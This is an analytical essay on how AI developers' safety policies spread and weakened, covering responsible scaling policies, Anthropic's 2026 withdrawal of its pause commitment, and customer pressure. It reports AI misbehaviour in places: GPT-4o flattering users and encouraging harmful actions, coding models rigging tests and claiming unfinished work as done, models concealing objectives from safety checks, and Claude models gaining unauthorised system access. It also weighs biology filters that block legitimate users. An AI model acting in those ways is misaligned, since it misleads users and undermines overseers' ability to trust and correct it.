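The British government was also involved from the start. In September 2023 its Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas the request covered, starting with "responsible capability scaling". Six companies had replied by 27 October: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. That day, the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explained that under responsible capability scaling, developers would decide in advance which risks to monitor, whom to notify, and how dangerous a model would have to be before they slowed down or paused.

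Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, part of its reply to the government, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies. In October 2023, OpenAI announced that a new team would write what it then called a Risk-Informed Development Policy, and described its progress on frontier safety as part of its contribution to the summit. OpenAI's promise came within about six weeks of Anthropic's announcement, but a government deadline fell between the two.

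Google DeepMind's policy also has mixed origins. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, wrote that the policy followed "the emerging approach of Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's phrase. They published four days before the next summit, in Seoul, where DeepMind planned to discuss the policy. The third version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), cites the British government, METR, Anthropic and OpenAI in a footnote on the wider discussion that informed it.

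The Seoul summit probably did more than anything else to raise the number of companies with scaling policies. On 21 May 2024, sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits each of them to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, in France. They had to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep it below those thresholds (AWSInsider, 2024). By 7 February 2025, four more companies had joined: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025).

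The timing fits this explanation well. All twelve companies on METR's list signed the commitments, and nine of them published their policies after the Seoul summit. Meta published a week before the French summit, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended it for fulfilling its Seoul commitment. xAI's draft came just after the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two leading Chinese developers, had neither signed nor published by the end of 2025. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies willing to publish were presumably also more willing to sign, and several signatories never produced a framework. But market pressure alone probably doesn't explain why policies appeared around February 2025.

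Rivalry probably deserves a small share of the credit and Anthropic's example a larger one. Neither OpenAI nor DeepMind gave pressure from customers or recruits as a reason for its policy, though companies rarely admit to such motives. Anthropic showed that a leading developer could publish detailed limits on itself and stay in business. It also gave other companies a text to work from, and Williams and Freund write that many modelled their frameworks on it. By the time of the Seoul summit, three of the leading developers had already done what governments were asking for, which made the request much easier to accept than an untried one would have been. OpenAI remarked that the new commitments aligned with steps it had already taken.

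OpenAI is the strongest evidence that rivalry itself spread these policies. It published its policy within three months of Anthropic's, well before the Seoul summit, and designed its own system instead of copying Anthropic's. But it had already made its White House commitments and received the British government's request, so it might well have published something similar that winter without Anthropic's example.

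### Practices that spread without a summit

Interpretability research and behaviour specifications also spread among rivals, with less help from governments. Amodei uses interpretability research as his example of imitation. A behaviour specification is a public document in which a developer describes how it wants its models to act. In May 2023, Anthropic published a list of principles for Claude, which it called a constitution. OpenAI published a more detailed Model Spec a year later, and Anthropic replaced its list with a much longer constitution in January 2026.

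This looks more like competition than the scaling policies do, because the companies kept improving on one another's work without a common deadline. Companies can still earn credit for it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on safety, praised Anthropic for publishing both its specifications and its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

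But these practices are also easier to copy. Interpretability can help a developer find faults in its own product, and it appeals to researchers every company wants to hire. A specification helps customers know what they are buying. Unlike either of these, a scaling policy requires a company, at least on paper, to hold back a finished model, so companies had more reason to adopt the document without its more demanding parts.

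### What the twelve policies contain

According to METR, all twelve companies' policies in December 2025 described safeguards for deployed models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only nine defined capability thresholds, which are the core of the original idea. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Cohere's framework mainly covers harms such as malware and discriminatory outputs, with little on catastrophe. On a strict count, therefore, fewer than twelve companies had policies like Anthropic's.

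Between March and December, the number of companies with conditions for halting deployment rose from eight to nine, and the number with conditions for halting development rose from seven to eight. But METR recorded only whether each element was present, so even a vague sentence could count.

In a more demanding test from the nonprofit SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs itself, with the four areas weighted equally. A policy gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 50% for a moderately detailed commitment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises. One of two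 researchers did the initial scoring for each area, and two others checked the results for consistency.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia each 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason to treat G42's third place with some caution.

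Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion. They call this the peer ceiling.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
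| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The low scores by themselves don't count heavily against the companies. The benchmark comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. The gap between the median score of 18% and 54% is harder to excuse, because a company could score 54% by borrowing provisions its competitors had already published, without new research. If companies were racing to match one another's best practice, that gap should be small.

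The gap between companies' policies and the best practices of their peers is widest in governance, where borrowing ought to be easiest. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, OpenAI has a board committee that can review safety decisions, and Nvidia commits to regular safety drills. Banks and nuclear operators have used such arrangements for years, yet hardly any of the other AI companies describe them. In risk analysis, even a company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score only 39%, so part of the problem may be that nobody has worked out good methods.

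The later policies are also weaker on average. The three companies that published before the Seoul summit scored 29% on average, compared with about 16% for the other nine. Late adopters had more examples to learn from, so a race to the top should have made their policies stronger. The pattern makes more sense if many late adopters were mainly trying to meet a deadline.

These scores measure documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests. Meta slightly outscored DeepMind because it made more explicit commitments, but AI Lab Watch, a project that also looks at what companies do, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Smaller companies may also find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to have to keep them. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as the frontier had the best provision on 16 of the 65 criteria.

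Some policies lost content when companies revised them. OpenAI's 2023 framework set up a dedicated effort to look for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed. By the time of the study, nine of the twelve companies scored zero on committing to such a search, and none scored above 10%. DeepMind had defined one threshold partly as doubling the pace of AI progress from 2020 to 2024, but in September 2025 it replaced this with "historical rates", without giving a number.

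xAI's changes were the most awkward. Its February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds, and in July it released Grok 4, a model whose performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded them. The final version, in August, omitted the thresholds. It also said that xAI "may" do things which the draft had said it would do, and it dropped a commitment to have outsiders test the company's safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might simplify its public document while improving its internal practice, but without a published explanation outsiders can't tell. Anthropic did at least explain itself at length when it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026.

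### From voluntary policy to law

In 2023 METR saw scaling policies as a trial run for regulation, not a replacement for it. It expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, but companies would work out the practical details and regulators could learn from the results. Politicians were discussing responsible scaling early on. METR's page, revised that October, linked to a speech by Donelan and a press release from a California state senator on the subject.

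California's SB 53 is the clearest example of a law that grew out of company scaling policies. It requires a large frontier developer to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. New York's RAISE Act also requires a published framework.

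The European Union has a similar rule. Its AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and these companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code is more specific than SB 53 about thresholds. A company must define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what a model can do, and at least one level must be higher than the model has already reached.

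Williams and Freund call the voluntary frameworks a foundation for all three sets of rules. This may be Anthropic's most important influence on its rivals. It came mostly through legislators, who by 2025 could point to frameworks that the largest American developers had already written.

The laws have in turn changed what companies write. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet its legal duties. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. xAI, which had weakened its policy the year before, was now strengthening it.

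But SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds, so a company with vague promises has less to violate than one with precise promises. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A fine of $1 million is small for companies that raise billions, though a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would presumably hurt it more. The Future of Life Institute judged that even the updated frameworks had "weak teeth". Some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes the final decision.

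## Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in 2026

Anthropic's first scaling policy included a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards were not ready. Anthropic withdrew it on 24 February 2026, arguing that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead. Keeping this promise could have set Anthropic back more than anything else in the policy, so the withdrawal is a good test of how well companies keep safety promises when they face competition.

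### How the promise changed

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to "pause the scaling" of its models or delay their release whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. It also said it would not consider a model acceptable just because other companies' models were equally dangerous, since that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

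Version 1.0 had a very narrow rival clause, meaning a term that lets a company change its safeguards according to what competitors do. According to the text Williams and Freund quote, Anthropic could loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to prevent it.

Anthropic widened the clause in version 2.0 (October 2024). The company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. This applied even if the competitor was not malicious and no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would then put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

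Version 2.2 kept the pause but added steps before it. Anthropic would first try quicker substitutes for a missing safeguard, such as blocking some answers or using a weaker model for certain subjects. If these failed, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any model at least as capable as that one until its security was good enough.

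The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists some smaller, earlier retreats. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models that reached the level below. In May 2025, the month it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, it decided their security measures did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick a model into helping them than to steal it. The explanation is reasonable, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it came into force.

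Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards now appear only as recommendations to the industry. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

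If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. It does not promise to delay when competitors are close and even one of them is careless, which is probably when it would be most tempted to cut corners.

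| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What competitors could change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Whenever it could not meet the procedures for a model's level | It might loosen its rules in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | If quicker substitutes failed, and during training until security was ready | It might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent ones |
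| 3.0 (February 2026) | With a highly capable model, if it is clearly ahead or all such rivals are careful | It will raise its safeguards if all such rivals have strong ones |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

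The old policy implied that later models would need security good enough to keep out a hostile government's hackers, though it never clearly defined that requirement. Anthropic needed that security unless it could point to a competitor going ahead without it. Under the new policy, Anthropic can go without it unless there is good evidence that its competitors have it or are far behind. The new policy therefore drops the requirement when Anthropic doesn't know what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack that information.

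After readers asked about the change, Anthropic said in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and described this as a clearer statement of the existing policy. The line about strongly considering a pause does not oblige Anthropic to do anything, though it may reassure people who already trust the company.

### Rival clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge it publicly. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 clause in one respect, because the competitor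 must already have released the system.

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta took a similar position by setting its thresholds according to whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. Read literally, this means a dangerous model could stay below the threshold because a competitor's model already offers the same help.

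All these terms encourage a company to consider how much danger its own model adds to what already exists, and the company can honestly conclude that it adds little. But if five companies each release a dangerous model on that basis, attackers can try five sets of safeguards and need to defeat only the weakest. In 2023, METR had suggested that scaling policies include some flexibility of this kind, provided that a company using it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe.

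No company appears to have invoked its clause. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", and it kept that sentence in version 3.4. Anthropic therefore rewrote its policy before the problem arose, and never had to make the public admission or the appeal to the government that using the old clause would have required.

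### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument was that AI risk is a collective action problem, which one company can't solve alone because the risk to society depends on what all developers do. It argued that if a careful company stopped and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told TIME more bluntly that he did not think it made sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

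In its announcement, Anthropic described three obstacles that made one another worse. Its test results, such as those for biological weapons, were ambiguous, so it lacked strong evidence to convince governments of the danger. American politics had meanwhile turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal safety legislation had made little progress. Some of the safeguards that the policy implied for later models were also more than any single company could implement. Anthropic considered defining those safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

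The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to conclude that a model was dangerous, because declaring that it had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level AI researcher. But it said that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

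Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had addressed the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. Version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not remove the threshold simply to avoid that work. Still, a company that judges its own models has an obvious interest in where the threshold is set.

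### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3.0 and had helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and disclosed in an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, that he has a financial interest in the company through her. His defence of the change relies less on competitors than Kaplan's does. He thinks the old policy was badly designed and that Anthropic should have changed it sooner.

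Karnofsky thinks a promise is most useful when it is difficult but achievable, as the ASL-3 rules against misuse were. To block help with biological weapons, Anthropic had to build filters, run them cheaply, handle customer complaints and get its cloud partners to use them too. Departments with other priorities cooperated because the company had publicly committed to the goal. He considers the ASL-3 security rules a more mixed case because staff disagreed about what they required. One reading was achievable but not very ambitious, and the other was unrealistic. The later levels lacked the urgency of ASL-3. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach them within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to secure the models against governments by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could either pursue projects that were unlikely to succeed or make small improvements and hope that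 the deadline never came.

He also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone. He expected that, in the political climate of early 2026, it would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals recruit and raise money. He does not rule out a pause in other circumstances, but thinks nobody can define those circumstances well enough in advance to make a sound promise. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he added that he had always expected scaling policies to work more through legislation than through voluntary restraint.

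Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. This is a serious problem for the race-to-the-top argument, because a good example can't influence a competitor like that. Karnofsky still hopes for a race to the top in the quality of what companies publish about their risks, but he no longer expects much from competition over the wording of their promises.

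The design flaws he describes are real and are a good reason to redraw thresholds and abandon impossible targets, but they don't fully explain why Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Competition made the promise too hard to keep. A developer with no competitors could have corrected the same flaws and kept a promise to stop when it could not make its models safe, because stopping would only have delayed its work.

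### Risk Reports, Roadmaps and matching competitors

Anthropic replaced the pause commitment mostly with promises to publish. It now issues a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its released models and of some that it uses only internally. In each report, Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant danger in itself, even if the model adds little to the total danger given competitors' models.

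The requirements are stricter when Anthropic thinks AI development across the industry poses a high risk and it relies on its competitors' behaviour to justify going ahead. It must then compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive's approval is no longer enough, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also agree. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps to choose its board.

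Outside review is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic strengthened this oversight by giving the Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the reviewers. In July it loosened the rules on internal sharing and stopped giving the complete report to all staff with ordinary clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the others receive a version with a few omissions.

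The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. Goals in the first Roadmap included finding faults in its safeguards more effectively than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, and keeping central records of all important AI development so that AI could search them for suspicious behaviour. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals were fairly easy, so meeting them is little evidence yet of whether the Roadmap will make Anthropic do difficult things.

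Anthropic also made a commitment that fits the race-to-the-top argument unusually well. If it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and it could match that safeguard at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so. Williams and Freund welcomed this and urged other companies to copy it. But Anthropic does not promise to delay a model while it catches up, and the cost condition excludes safeguards that would be much more expensive for Anthropic than for its competitor. The commitment should help spread inexpensive improvements, the kind that competition already spreads best.

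### What the critics said

Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to admit in advance that it would not keep the promise, but he still considers the promise broken. People had relied on it when deciding whether to support the company or work there, and he thinks breaking it makes future agreements harder, both between AI companies and with governments. He now regards everything in the policy as a statement of intent. He has promised that if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at great cost, he will say publicly that he was wrong.

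Much of the argument is about what Anthropic had led people to believe. The policy always allowed for revisions, but Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz also quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Hubinger replies that he meant only that the conditions were clearly written, not that Anthropic would never change them.

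Habryka's argument seems stronger. Outsiders can rely very little on a promise that a company can withdraw whenever keeping it becomes inconvenient, however clearly the company words it. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, largely conceded the point. He wrote that the company and many of its staff had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism. Even so, neither Habryka nor Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have paused merely because it had said it would.

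Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, blames AI companies for the competition that Anthropic now cites. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, he argued that the companies had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said. Anthropic was the most striking case only because it had talked most about safety. The charge of stalling is somewhat unfair to Anthropic, which has publicly supported regulation. But Williams and Freund make a milder version of it, arguing that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for stronger rules.

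Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later viewed it more favourably. They saw three choices for Anthropic: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it on paper and eventually use the rival clause, or openly replace it with something else. They preferred the last, partly because relying on the clause would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much danger its models added. They had also never thought a pause was likely.

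They worry that a Risk Report won't cause as much alarm as a pause would have. By stopping work, a leading company would have signaled, at its own expense, that it believed its own warnings. In a Risk Report, the company can call the risk unacceptable and still justify releasing the model. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, marks its own progress and decides what to leave out. They suggest promises it could have made without waiting for anyone, such as a minimum staffing level for the Roadmap.

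### What other companies did next

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, but there is little sign that they did. The leading American developers had fuller safety frameworks by July 2026, though legal deadlines explain this better than anything Anthropic did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had less to abandon, because about a year earlier they had made their safeguards partly conditional on what competitors did. When Anthropic changed its policy, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* judged that none of the three had a robust commitment against releasing AI that it considered highly dangerous.

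There is also no clear evidence that a competitor has chosen to copy the Risk Reports or the Roadmap. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. California's SB 53 and the European code of practice require companies to report broadly similar information, so such reporting may spread by law, as scaling policies did.

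Anthropic's record suggests that a public promise can make a company take expensive measures, but only up to a point. Anthropic built and kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it could afford. It dropped the pause commitment before the commitment had set it back at all, once it expected that pausing would mean losing its place among the leading developers. Breaking the promise damaged its reputation, but no other leading developer had made a firmer one, so disappointed customers and recruits had no better alternative. Competition is much more effective at keeping a company from falling below its rivals' standards than at holding it to a standard that nobody else has adopted.

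Companies can still hold back without a prior commitment. Anthropic later delayed the general release of Mythos, and OpenAI paused in August 2026. But competitors can't plan around restraint that depends on a company's judgement at the time. A rival has reason to follow a careful company only if it expects the caution to last, and Anthropic's rivals had less reason to expect this after February 2026.

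## What customers reward: sycophancy, biology filters and data retention

Customers can pressure a developer without any promise like the one Anthropic withdrew, because they can take their business elsewhere. In 2025 and 2026, customers got some faults fixed very quickly, but they also rewarded a fault and objected to safeguards that mainly protect other people.

### The flattering update of April 2025

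On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT replied "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger" to a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder and had asked for affirmations about going hungry.

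The fault came partly from giving users what they appeared to like. In reinforcement learning, a developer asks a model for responses, rates them, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's ratings combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI initially thought that the new signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

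For example, suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The candid answer wins by 7.6 to 6.3 if approval counts for 10% of the total, but loses by 7.5 to 6 if approval counts for half. The flattering answer starts to win when approval counts for more than about 29%, and a developer that doesn't test for flattery may not notice when it passes that point.

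OpenAI had no such test, although its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. It tried the update on a small group of users, who liked it, but some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impression, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that day that the company was working on fixes "asap, some today". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to treat faults such as deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact) as reasons to block a release, even when users in trials liked the model.

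This episode gives the race-to-the-top argument limited support. OpenAI withdrew a faulty product within days, partly because users complained, whereas scaling policies took between three months and nearly two years to reach other companies. But users' approval had also helped to cause the fault. Users rate one answer at a time, often an answer about themselves, and flattery is much harder to recognise there than in somebody else's conversation. OpenAI's explanation also didn't mention competitors, so the episode is better evidence that complaints influence developers than that rivalry does.

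### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. OpenAI reported that the new model gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time in tests designed to provoke flattery, down from 14.5%. If customers consistently rewarded honesty, they should have welcomed the change.

Many users protested instead, and some wrote about losing a friend. Within about a day, Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back. A week later, OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer, adding small touches such as "Good question", and said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

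The protesters had various reasons for wanting the model back, and the version they missed was less flattering than the April one, which OpenAI had already withdrawn. Some preferred its writing style, some were annoyed that a tool they used every day had disappeared without warning, and some were attached to the warmth that makes a flattering model hard to give up. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers, and a small group of devoted users kept it available for six months. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

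The August backlash is a harder problem for the race-to-the-top argument than the April update, when customers and safety researchers eventually wanted the same thing. In August a developer lost goodwill by reducing a known fault, and a less scrupulous rival could have offered the protesters what they missed.

### Coding models that cheated on tests

Programmers have been much less forgiving of models that deceive them. Developers train coding models on tasks that a computer can check automatically, usually by running tests on the finished program. A model can earn the reward by writing a program that works, but it can also write code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer, or change the test itself. For example, if a program is supposed to add any two numbers and the test only checks 2 + 3, a program that always returns 5 will pass, but it will give the wrong answer to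 a customer who enters 2 + 4.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, became well known for such shortcuts. When Anthropic released Claude 4 three months later, it reported that the new models were 65% less likely to take them on tasks especially open to cheating. OpenAI's o3 had a similar problem. In June 2025, METR found that o3 had tried to cheat in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks, though in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set. When OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, it reported that 2.1% of the model's responses were deceptive in conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, down from 4.8% for o3. Deceptive responses included claims to have finished work that the model had not done.

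In this case, customers and safety researchers wanted the same problem fixed. A programmer who pays for a working program and gets a fake one finds out fairly soon and can quickly switch to another company's model. Safety researchers worry about the same behaviour because a model that games its tests may also game the tests that developers use to decide whether it is dangerous. Neither company needed a law to start work on the problem, and both advertised their progress. Copying may have had little influence, since each company was hearing the same complaint from its own customers.

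The reductions are less reassuring than they look, because each developer chose its own tests and compared its new model with its own old one. Cheating also gets harder to detect as models improve. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its October 2026 securities filing that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic said that its ability to measure its models' alignment (how reliably they pursue the goals their developers intend) "may decline as a result". Customers punish only the cheating they catch, so a developer that responds only to them has as much reason to make cheating less visible as to remove it. Training against visible failures could also make cheating less visible by accident.

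Coding models were still using forbidden methods in 2026. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* notes that in July of that year the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

### The commercial cost of biology filters

In October 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic's strict biology filters block legitimate users and that competitors use this to sell their own models. The complaint is plausible because few people who ask about dangerous biology are attackers. Suppose a filter screens a million biology questions, ten of them from someone planning an attack. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops nine dangerous questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. The customers who asked the harmless questions know that the filter blocked them. Nobody can identify an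 attack it prevented, and most victims of such an attack would not have been Anthropic's customers.

Developers can make a filter less annoying. When Fable 5, the model Anthropic released generally in June 2026, blocks a question about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, it can pass the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. The rate probably varies widely between customers, since a virologist may trigger the filter every day and an accountant hardly ever. Anthropic also gave approved biology researchers access to Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Vetting customers lets a company relax the filter for the people it most inconveniences, though small laboratories may find it harder to get approval.

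Anthropic was also criticised for hiding a Fable 5 restriction. It had limited the model's help with developing frontier language models without telling users when the limit applied, and expected this to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. After the criticism, it told Fortune (2026) that "We made the wrong tradeoff", apologised and made the limit visible. It kept the restriction, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the filter. Disclosure was a real but small gain for the critics, and Anthropic soon faced greater pressure over data retention.

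No public figure exists for the sales that biology filters have cost Anthropic, and Amodei has an obvious reason to mention the cost, since doing so makes the company look principled. But customer demand fairly clearly pushes against strict filters, since most customers gain no more from them than New York's drivers did from a strict emissions test. If Anthropic keeps its filters anyway, something other than customer demand must explain it, such as its managers' convictions, its staff or the law.

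### Thirty days of customer data

Many businesses buy AI with zero data retention, which means the developer discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic ended this for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To use either model, organisations that had zero retention would have to let Anthropic or their cloud provider keep the data for 30 days. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

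Anthropic had a good safety reason for keeping user data. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when a developer looks at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. A spying or extortion campaign may consist of many requests that each look harmless. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers could look at conversations that automatic systems had flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each time they did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* reports that Anthropic might keep flagged material for up to two years.

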